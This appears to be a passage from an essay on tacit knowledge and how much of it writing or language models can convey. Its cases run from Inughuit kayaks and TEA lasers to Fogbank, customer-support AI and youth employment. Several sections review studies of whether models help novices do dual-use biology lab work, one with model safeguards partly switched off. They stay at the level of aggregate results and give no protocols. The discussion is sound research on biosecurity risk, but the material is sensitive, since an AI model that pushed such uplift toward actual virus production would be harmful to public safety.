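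A shortage of materials may also have contributed. *Of Skin and Bones* (Vitale and Grønnow, 2024) examines a sled that British explorers acquired from the Inughuit in 1818. Its makers had lashed together 89 pieces, nearly all bone, antler or ivory, with only three small pieces of wood. European whalers later traded wood with the Inughuit, so kayaks may have been easier to build by the 1860s. But wood alone would not explain why the new kayaks looked like those of Baffin Island. That resemblance is the best evidence that the Inughuit lacked know-how as well as materials.

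### Medicinal plants and single languages

Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte (2021) estimated how much knowledge of medicinal plants in North America, the northwest Amazon and New Guinea could disappear with the languages of the people who hold it. Cámara-Leret told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, that more than 75% of this knowledge was held in only one language. In the northwest Amazon, where they studied 645 plant species and 37 languages, the figure was 91%, according to Mongabay's *Extinction of indigenous languages leads to loss of exclusive knowledge*.

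UZH News' *Language extinction triggers loss of unique medicinal knowledge* reports that threatened languages account for over 86% of the medicinal knowledge found in only one language in North America and the Amazon, and 31% in New Guinea. Fewer than 5% of the medicinal plant species are threatened, so the plants are likely to outlast many of the languages in which people explain their uses.

Cámara-Leret and Bascompte took their data from written surveys, so these percentages don't estimate how much knowledge is unwritten. A language model may have trained on any of the uses they counted, and uses that nobody recorded are missing from the totals. Uneven surveys could also make knowledge look more exclusive than it is. If researchers spend years in one village and a week in the next, a remedy that both villages use may appear to belong only to the first.

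Even when a plant's use is recorded, the know-how needed to make it work may be left out. A survey might record that a community treats fever with the bark of a certain tree, but not what a healer's apprentice would learn, such as how to recognise the tree, how long to boil the bark and when a patient has had enough.

It's also uncertain how much knowledge is lost when people change languages. *The forest of knowledge under global change* assumes as a worst case that all of it is lost, but acknowledges that some may persist. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* found that students who were less skilled in their indigenous language also knew less about birds and the traditional uses of plants. Most of the local names have no established translation. But schooling and city life could weaken both language skills and knowledge of birds and plants, so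 the correlation does not show that losing the language causes the loss of knowledge.

### What video adds

Online videos now show people making stone tools, shaping loaves and building kayaks, so a beginner can watch a master without living nearby. A good instructor can slow down a strike, show it from two sides and point to the right angle while naming it. Of the teaching methods in the toolmaking experiment, video provides demonstration, gestures and speech, but nobody can adjust the viewer's grip. A live video call allows some correction, because the teacher can see the pupil's mistakes.

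Video can also preserve causally opaque steps, because a camera left running records everything in view, whether or not anyone knows it matters. But editing can remove those steps. A ten-minute film about manioc bread could easily cut the days of waiting because nothing seems to happen in them.

Fast movements are hard to film with an ordinary camera, which may take 30 pictures a second. If a hammerstone moves at 5 metres a second, it travels about 17 centimetres between pictures, so the film may miss the moment of impact. A high-speed camera would fix this.

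Force is harder to recover. If dough behaved like a simple spring, the force needed to press into it would be:

*F* = *kx*

Here *k* is the stiffness of the dough and *x* is how far the baker's fingers sink in. Pressing 1 centimetre deep takes 5 newtons of force if the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre, and 20 newtons if it is 2,000. The two presses could look identical on film. A viewer who knew the stiffness could calculate the force, but the baker is pressing the dough to find out how stiff it is. Researchers who train robots on videos of people have the same difficulty.

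Pictures and sound recordings convey nothing about smell unless somebody mentions it, and a beginner still has to smell a few sourdough starters to know what "too sharp" means.

Researchers could measure how much these gaps matter by adding two groups to Morgan and colleagues' experiment, one that learns from a narrated video and one that gets only its transcript.

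## How much laboratory technique is missing from written methods?

Scientists try harder than most craftspeople to write their techniques down. A research paper usually has a methods section, which should tell other scientists enough to repeat the work. When they follow it and fail, researchers can ask what it left out.

### The TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the highest pressure anyone else had managed. Physicists wanted higher pressure because it gave more power. The device, called the TEA laser, was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

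For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins conducted interviews at seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded. The laboratories that built a working laser had learned from people who already had one, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved. Of the 12 main transfers of know-how that Collins traced, four involved somebody moving between laboratories for a long period.

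Some of the gaps were deliberate, because the laboratories were competing with one another. Scientists often answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing more, and one told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth." Visitors could not ask about details they didn't realize were important.

Even scientists with working lasers didn't always know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant, and a Canadian expert spotted this only because of previous experience. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

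Written information could also mislead. For one version of the laser, the original builders supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed them roughly into shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimated that sharing this discovery could have saved about six months and £2,000. A model trained on the equations alone might likewise have specified unnecessary precision.

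The early papers were a weak test of what writing can convey, because their authors mainly wanted to establish priority. A later article was far more thorough, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory trying to follow it first phoned the authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins did not yet know whether that attempt had worked, and he acknowledged that somebody might build the laser without personal contact by reinventing it.

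### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later studied a measurement that took much longer to spread (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, 2000). A crystal's quality factor, or Q, indicates how slowly it stops vibrating. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. A team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire, but for about 20 years nobody elsewhere measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western scientists came to doubt the Russian results.

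To measure Q, physicists hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate and time how quickly the vibration fades. It shrinks to about 37% of its original size in a time *τ* given by:

*τ* = *Q* / (π*f*)

Here *f* is the frequency, about 40,000 vibrations a second for these crystals. The best Western result corresponds to a fading time of about 7 minutes, and the best Russian one to about 53 minutes.

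The difficulty is that the thread and its clamp also drain energy from the crystal. The losses add up as follows:

1/*Q*(measured) = 1/*Q*(crystal) + 1/*Q*(suspension)

A poorly made suspension can hide a crystal's high Q. If the crystal has a Q of 4 × 10⁸ but the suspension alone would limit it to 2 × 10⁷, the measured Q is about 1.9 × 10⁷.

In 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still didn't measure a high Q. The visitor left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. They kept trying because working beside him had convinced them that he knew what he was doing. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. In June 1999, after another week with him,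 they measured a Q above 10⁸.

Greasing the thread was part of the technique. The Moscow group had published advice to put a film of fat, such as pork fat, between the thread and the crystal. But too much grease made the thread wobble, and too little made it stick and slip. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the amount by looking at the band it left on the crystal. They also learned to grease a thread by running it behind an ear, which worked only for people with the right kind of skin.

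Other lessons would have been easy to write down. The Russian visitor hung his crystals on very short threads, which made it less likely that the frequencies of crystal and thread would match. He saved the best vacuum for final measurements, which halved the preparation time for the rest. He was also prepared to keep adjusting the apparatus for days, whereas the Glasgow team would have accepted a result after a morning. Collins suggests that papers report how hard an experiment was. An author could write, for example, that the first success took 17 months and 165 attempts and that a new sample now takes about seven, so readers would know that 20 failures prove very little.

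The right amount of grease is a harder case because the physicists had no words for it. Somebody could have weighed a thread before and after greasing it, but the measurement would have been useful only if weight was the property that mattered, which nobody had established.

In July 1999 an Australian group reported that it had repeated the Russian results without personal contact, using tungsten wire instead of silk. A laboratory can sometimes rediscover what a paper omits by running its own experiments, although in this case that took about as long as waiting for the Russians to visit.

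### Cancer experiments

Collins picked lasers and sapphire because they were instructive cases. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology shows how common such gaps are in one field. Its researchers chose 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012 and tried to write a complete plan for repeating each one.

Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they could not design a protocol to repeat any of the experiments from the original paper alone. They needed only a few clarifications for 9% of the experiments, and strong or extreme clarification for 20%. Even when they needed only a few, the paper might have omitted catalogue numbers for materials, cell density or some instrument settings.

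The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. Some tracked down former colleagues or sent detailed protocols. For 32%, they didn't help at all or never replied. One author answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used". Authors who faced longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful, so workload explains little of the difference in helpfulness.

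Nearly all of this missing information is easy to put into words. The researchers presumably knew which product they had bought and how many cells they had used, or could have looked it up. They left it out because journals limit space and because the details seemed obvious to them, though they may not be obvious to another laboratory. A better methods section, or a model with access to laboratory notebooks, could supply much of it.

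The team then wrote detailed protocols with whatever help it had received, and other scientists reviewed them. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments it began (67%) needed changes to the protocol before they would work, and the team managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. Some changes were routine adjustments, but in one experiment the mice did not develop the tumours that the rest of the work required. The project eventually completed 50 experiments from 23 papers.

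The 67% figure does not measure how often tacit knowledge was missing. Errington and colleagues point out that the replicating laboratory may have departed from the protocol without noticing, or that the original result may have been wrong. Cells and animals also vary between laboratories, so a protocol that worked in 2011 might need changes even if the scientist who wrote it were there to help.

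### How models do on tests

Language models should be good at supplying details that one document omits but others in the corpus include, which gives them an advantage over someone with a single paper. If one article omits the usual density of a cell culture, hundreds of others may give it, and manuals and forums may explain what goes wrong when the density is too high.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical troubleshooting of failed experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR also says that AI systems now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

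Beginners can gain some of this ability by using models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems, none of which involved handling equipment. Ten participants without a science background did the written tests, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one longer computing task each.

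Using models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making them about three and a half times as likely to be right. The study's headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%.

On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, so the novices' higher score doesn't mean that they had become better virologists. On a molecular biology test, experts still outscored novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%. A model working alone scored 49.2%, so novices evidently failed to get, or didn't trust, answers that the models could have given them.

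Some newer tests come closer to what scientists do between experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turns private laboratory records into 20 tasks. In each task, an AI agent sees everything the laboratory knew at some point and has to decide what to do next. The researchers score its answer against criteria based on the laboratory's real decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met just over 40% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The score does not measure how well their choices would have worked, because the laboratory's decision may not have been the only reasonable one.

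OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes another gap in the written record. The images in scientific papers are usually selected for publication, while everyday work in a wet lab, where people handle biological samples, also produces failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model trained mainly on published images may be much better at recognizing a successful experiment than the many forms a partly successful one can take. OpenAI's test consists of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

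### The Active Site trial

None of these tests measures whether a beginner with a model can do the work by hand. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest trial of this question so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

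Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual biological safeguards switched off. Everyone took a four-hour class in using models before learning which group they were in. The only laboratory training they received was in safety.

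Participants had goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included things they didn't need. They could try each of the five tasks as often as they liked. The three "core" tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a type of virus that cannot replicate by itself. Scientists who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results. The success rates below come from the paper and from Active Site's own summary.

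| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result, in the last row, was that four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have been ahead.

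The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the group with models succeeded more often and about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because it leaves out those who dropped out.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI assistance makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest disadvantage to a very useful advantage. People with AI assistance also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

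Most forecasters had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of each group that would complete the core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Richard Clark's explanation of surgeons' omissions suggests a possible reason, which is that experts no longer notice the steps they perform automatically and so may underestimate how hard those steps are for a beginner. With so few virologists, though, the difference could also be due to chance.

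### Why tacit knowledge may not be the explanation

One possible explanation is that models can supply the theory but the beginners lacked the hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues take this seriously, though the trial can't separate it from several other explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because a demonstration conveys sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text does.

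So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rate, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models also gave bad advice. In the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at the research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. They concluded that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

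Many participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a struggling culture would seem an obvious thing to share. But neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells, so using the models better may not simply mean using them more. A beginner may not know which details to mention or when an answer is wrong.

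Tacit knowledge alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between tasks. More than half the participants managed to grow cells without a mentor, even in the group that had no models. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Far fewer participants succeeded at assembling DNA, which depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. DNA assembly also takes manual skill, so the contrast is only suggestive.

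Finally, no group learned from a mentor. Measuring how much of a skill is missing from text requires comparing people who have only text with people who get full training. This trial measured what models add to an internet that already includes video. A third group with an experienced tutor would show how much the other two groups were missing. If tutored beginners also mostly failed in eight weeks, the tasks would be too hard for the time available.

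People who discuss the risk of biological weapons often treat tacit knowledge as a reassuring obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that the term can cover any know-how a laboratory experiment requires. They warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because some of that know-how is basic skill people can learn. The results for growing cells are consistent with this view.

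Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the problems from the trial. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model got both right. Inaccurate advice was one possible explanation for the disappointing result, so a new trial with the 2026 models would better test how much hands-on skill matters. After learning the 2025 results, forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030.

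New models can come out before such trials finish. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a more encouraging result but only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees without laboratory experience to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. The work took three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

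Three of the five people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If four of the ten would have succeeded with or without the model, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on the second attempt, which makes four with the model and two without, although the paper reports three without. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what beginners can do alone.

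In preliminary sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers expected spoken and visual instructions to help, but people found them distracting and mostly relied on text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, though volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

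A general description of a machine is of limited use to someone working with a particular one. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, observes that a correct protocol can still fail because a novice doesn't know which tube or setting it refers to. An experienced colleague could point to the right one, but a model would need to see the machine and recognise its parts to help.

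### Goggles, protocols and robots

In 2025, Le Cong and colleagues introduced LabOS, a system in which a lab worker wears goggles with a camera and a model processes video of the worker's hands. The system can compare the work with the protocol and alert the worker to mistakes, which neither a written protocol nor a YouTube video can do.

Scientists seem to want roughly this kind of help. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), they said spoken guidance would leave their hands free, while diagrams on a screen could serve as a reference. Some disliked the idea of an assistant that interrupts, but wanted it to step in when they were about to make a costly mistake. One also described work with things "you cannot see by eye", for which "you have to train your muscle memory." A camera that captures only what the worker can see would help little with this. It also wouldn't record how hard a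 hand is pressing, just as a film of a baker doesn't.

The recordings may be as valuable as the advice. If goggles film thousands of people doing the same procedure, and the laboratory records which attempts worked, researchers could use a model to search for differences that nobody had thought to mention. They might find that the successful workers all waited longer before one step, much as a visitor might have noticed the short threads in Moscow.

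Another approach leaves the handwork to trained people. In December 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-5 made a protocol for cloning, the copying of DNA, much more efficient over several rounds. In each round the model suggested changes, scientists tested them in the laboratory, and the model used the results to suggest more. GPT-5 did not need to know how to handle a pipette, because the scientists did. In Stanley and Krakauer's terms for motor skill, the model contributed knowledge of what to do and the scientists contributed the acuity. Because the scientists tested each suggestion, the model could also find improvements that no text contained.

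That arrangement is only as fast as the people doing the experiments. A 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory (reported in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

Automated laboratories aim to remove that limit by having robots do the handwork. In the sapphire paper, Collins lists packaging an experiment in a machine as one way a difficult skill becomes routine. Automation also changes what a written method can contain, because a robot needs an exact value for every volume, speed and waiting time, and it can log all of them. Another laboratory with the same robot could repeat the procedure from the log, without phoning to ask how many cells "a standard procedure" involves.

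A laboratory robot's log is complete only while everything works. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories where machines run experiments around the clock, on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. As the title suggests, people still have to step in when something goes wrong. A student who can recognise a jammed gripper from a blurry camera image, and knows which command will free it, has a skill that did not exist before the robot. Unless the laboratory also records these repairs, other laboratories that buy the same machine will have to learn them from the student.

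## What do organisations know that their documents omit?

Much of what an organisation knows is spread across many people and held in its routines, relations and equipment. This institutional knowledge is harder to collect than what one person knows. If only one student knows how to free a jammed laboratory robot, the laboratory can ask that student to write down the fix. But a hospital admits, treats and discharges patients every day, and probably nobody who works there could describe every step.

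### Time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that central planners could never run an economy well, because the knowledge they would need does not exist in any one place. A committee of experts might collect most scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) pointed out that nearly everyone also has some useful knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by using space on tramp steamers, cargo ships without a fixed schedule, that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty. He also wrote that knowing a machine is idle can be as useful as knowing about a better technique.

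Most of this knowledge is easy to put into words, but it soon goes out of date. Anyone could write "The ship leaves half empty on Thursday", for example, but nobody can use that information once the ship has left. A model trained on last year's text can learn how the shipping trade works, but to find space on a ship this week it needs current information from someone who has it.

Hayek also argued that statistics cannot convey such knowledge to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Language models weaken this part of his argument, since a model can read 10,000 separate messages without first reducing them to totals. They do less to address his point that people's local knowledge is useful only if they make the decision themselves or actively cooperate with whoever does.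 For example, a foreman who expects head office to take away an idle machine has little reason to report it.

Hayek's solution was the price system. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, most of them without needing to know why. So a model trained on a century of tin prices could learn when tin was scarce, but not which mine had closed.

### How organisations remember

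The economists Nelson and Winter (1982) argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that "organizations remember by doing". In their view, a company stores most of its working knowledge in routines, the regular patterns of activity that its employees repeat.

Employees have to know when to do their jobs as well as how. On an assembly line, the arrival of a half-built car tells the next worker to start, so nobody needs to say or write anything. Clocks, gauges and glances can also serve as signals. Nelson and Winter's clearest example is the hand signal that tells a crane operator to lower the hook a little more. It works only if one person can see that the hook is too high and knows how to make the signal, and the other understands it and can lower the hook by the right amount.

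Nelson and Winter thought that blueprints are only a small part of what a company has to remember. A company with the right staff, equipment and instructions cannot produce anything until its employees interpret one another's messages correctly. Once they do, they may need the blueprints only to find out what has gone wrong. Even where a company could keep written records, doing the work is often a cheaper way to remember how to do it.

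Employees also come to use words such as "promptly" or "too hot" in ways specific to their workplace, so an outsider can misread their documents. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case from a chemical plant where a computer controlled the reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was programmed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers who wrote this instruction meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant settings such as the position of a valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add more catalyst, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

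If organisations remember by doing, they should also forget what they stop doing. Nelson and Winter note that a lathe operator does not need to stay in practice at making parts for a product the company discontinued three years ago. The loss of skill is a problem only if the company wants to make the product again.

### Fogbank

The United States government had to do this with Fogbank, a classified material used in some nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed Fogbank to refurbish the W76 warhead. Fogbank had last been made in the 1980s, and most of the facilities that produced it were gone.

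The Government Accountability Office's audit *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. It planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new plant before full production, but the plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule, and the difficulties with Fogbank cost $69 million.

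The agency disputed part of this account. It denied having lost the recipe, in answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said that any new production line for a complex material runs into difficulties, and that the loss of experienced staff had made these worse. By then it was making Fogbank again, and said the new material was at least as good as the old.

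The records were poor, so this story can't show that written records are unable to preserve a skill, though people sometimes tell it as proof of that. The money spent is also a bad measure of what forgetting cost, because only $22 million went on solving the production problems, while $23 million went on developing a substitute and $24 million on keeping another plant ready to assemble warheads. The auditors put much of the blame on management, and noted that the delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme.

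The case does show how easily an organisation can overestimate its own memory. In 2000 the agency considered a substitute that would have been cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

### A second shift at a car plant

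The Fogbank case suggests that know-how leaves with the people who have it, but some of it stays in the organisation. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) is a study of detailed production records from a major carmaker's assembly plant, where defects per car fell by about 70% over the first eight weeks of production.

The plant added a second shift some weeks after the first, and the new shift's defect rate was about as low as the first shift's had become by then. If the first shift's improvement had depended mainly on what its workers knew, the new crew would have had to start again from a high defect rate. Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers had not retained most of the knowledge, even though much of the learning had come through them.

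A worker might find that a door keeps catching on its frame and report it, and an engineer might then adjust the fixture that holds the door in place. Anyone who later worked at that station would fit the door correctly, even if they had never heard about the problem, because the know-how would now be in the position of the fixture. Nelson and Winter had similarly suggested that a complex machine can embody what amounts to tacit knowledge, because it does the job although nobody can explain how.

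The second shift could also have learned from the first by watching and asking, so its good start does not prove that all the knowledge was in the equipment and procedures. Still, the plant had good systems for measuring and correcting defects, and the results are consistent with those systems turning what individuals noticed into lasting changes.

A skill can become unavailable when an experienced worker retires. Anyone can still measure an adjusted fixture, however, and the plant's repair reports may explain the adjustment. These measurements and reports are unlikely to be in a public corpus, but the carmaker could give them to a model.

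### Reasons that nobody recorded

Even in software companies, where the product is itself text, designers' reasons often survive only as oral history within a project, according to Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. At a 2026 conference on software architecture, several research groups presented attempts to use AI to recover the design of programs from their code. They largely succeeded in finding the parts of a program and how these depend on one another, but largely failed to recover the ideas that led the designers to arrange it that way.

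Some of what a programmer needs to know isn't in the program. Shaw describes an engineer whose software measured silicon wafers in a semiconductor factory. The software collected some data only for its own use, but people elsewhere found the data and came to rely on it, and they complained when he changed what it collected. He couldn't have learned that they relied on it by reading his own code.

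Shaw also visited a chemical company that had moved its monitoring into a central control room and ended up with less control than it had expected. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems as they walked around the plant, from a new smell, a change in a sound or a whiff of oil, and they no longer got these warnings in the control room. The company may not have known that it relied on these warnings until it lost them. A model trained on the plant's instrument readings would also lack them.

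Shaw cites a news report that Ford found it had lost critical knowledge by trying to replace people with AI, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers. This is a secondhand account of one company, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### An assistant for customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of AI spreading unwritten know-how within a company. It followed 5,172 customer support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

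An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novices and low-skilled workers. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI at Work* (2023), offered "suggestive evidence" that the assistant spreads the "potentially tacit knowledge" of the better workers. The assistant had learned from past conversations, including which ones went well, so it could pick up, for example, which question a good support worker asks first when a customer can't log in, even if no manual mentions it.

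Several of the study's results fit this reading. With the assistant, weaker workers began to write more like the strongest ones. When the assistant went down, people who had used it for some time still did better than before they had it, so they had learned something. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which appeared often enough in its training data for the assistant to learn from them, though an individual worker might not have met enough of them to do so.

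Some of these results have other possible explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved workers' English, and clearer English alone could resolve conversations sooner. The underlying language model had also learned a lot about polite and helpful replies before it saw any of the company's conversations. A worker who improves by copying its suggestions might be learning general conventions of customer service, which are widely available online, rather than the habits of the company's best workers.

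An employer could separate these by giving some workers an assistant trained on the best workers' conversations, some an assistant trained on average workers' conversations, and some an assistant trained on no workers' conversations. The experts' conversations may make less difference to newer models, as in the experiment with math tutors. If so, a current model might help novices as much without the company's data, except on problems specific to the company's products.

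Even on the most favourable reading, the best workers' know-how was unwritten only in that nobody had stated it as advice. These workers, like the tutors, typed the results of that know-how into every conversation.

The small loss of quality among the strongest workers makes sense if they had little to learn from suggestions based on work like their own. If they later start accepting the assistant's suggestions instead of finding their own solutions, their conversations will contain fewer new solutions for the next version to learn.

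### Does experience protect jobs?

In the United States, young workers have lost ground in the jobs most exposed to AI, although AI might be expected to make experience less valuable by spreading what experienced workers know. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. According to the abstract of its first version, reprinted by beSpacific (2025), employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to others, even after allowing for changes that affected whole companies.

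The gap has since widened. In a revision with data to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with young workers' employment in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no evidence of widespread job losses.

In a passage Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes, the economists suggest that this may be because AI replaces the "book-learning" of formal education more easily than the "idiosyncratic tips and tricks that accumulate with experience". Young workers have plenty of book-learning but few of these tricks.

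They call this only "one possibility", and the payroll records can't confirm it because they contain ages but no measure of what people know. Older workers are also more likely than younger ones to have clients who trust them, and may cost more to dismiss. And a company that stops hiring will soon have fewer 23-year-olds, regardless of what young workers know.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. The patterns are weaker after allowing for education, and stronger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before generative AI. Other economists have blamed higher interest rates, which make companies cut back on hiring. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replies that interest rates affect employment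 in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs.

The Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That supports the pattern, but ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year needs another explanation.

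Customer service is one of the occupations in which SIEPR shows employment falling among young workers while holding steady or growing among older ones. This can be true even though novices benefited most from AI in the study of support workers. If each novice resolves 34% more issues and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 25% fewer novices (1 − 1/1.34). Young people could then be losing jobs because AI spreads experienced workers' know-how, which is nearly the opposite of the suggestion that AI cannot replace it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know what the remaining workers do and whether experience still affects their results as much.

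### Interviews by a model

Companies have long questioned employees to record what they know, and can now use a language model to do it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built one to find out what the columns in a company's data table mean. Companies have many tables with column names that only a few employees can explain.

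The interviewer, which runs on GPT-4o mini, starts with someone near the bottom of the hierarchy. It asks a question, rewrites its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10 and lists what is missing. Then it either asks another question or moves on to someone else, starting with anyone an employee has recommended.

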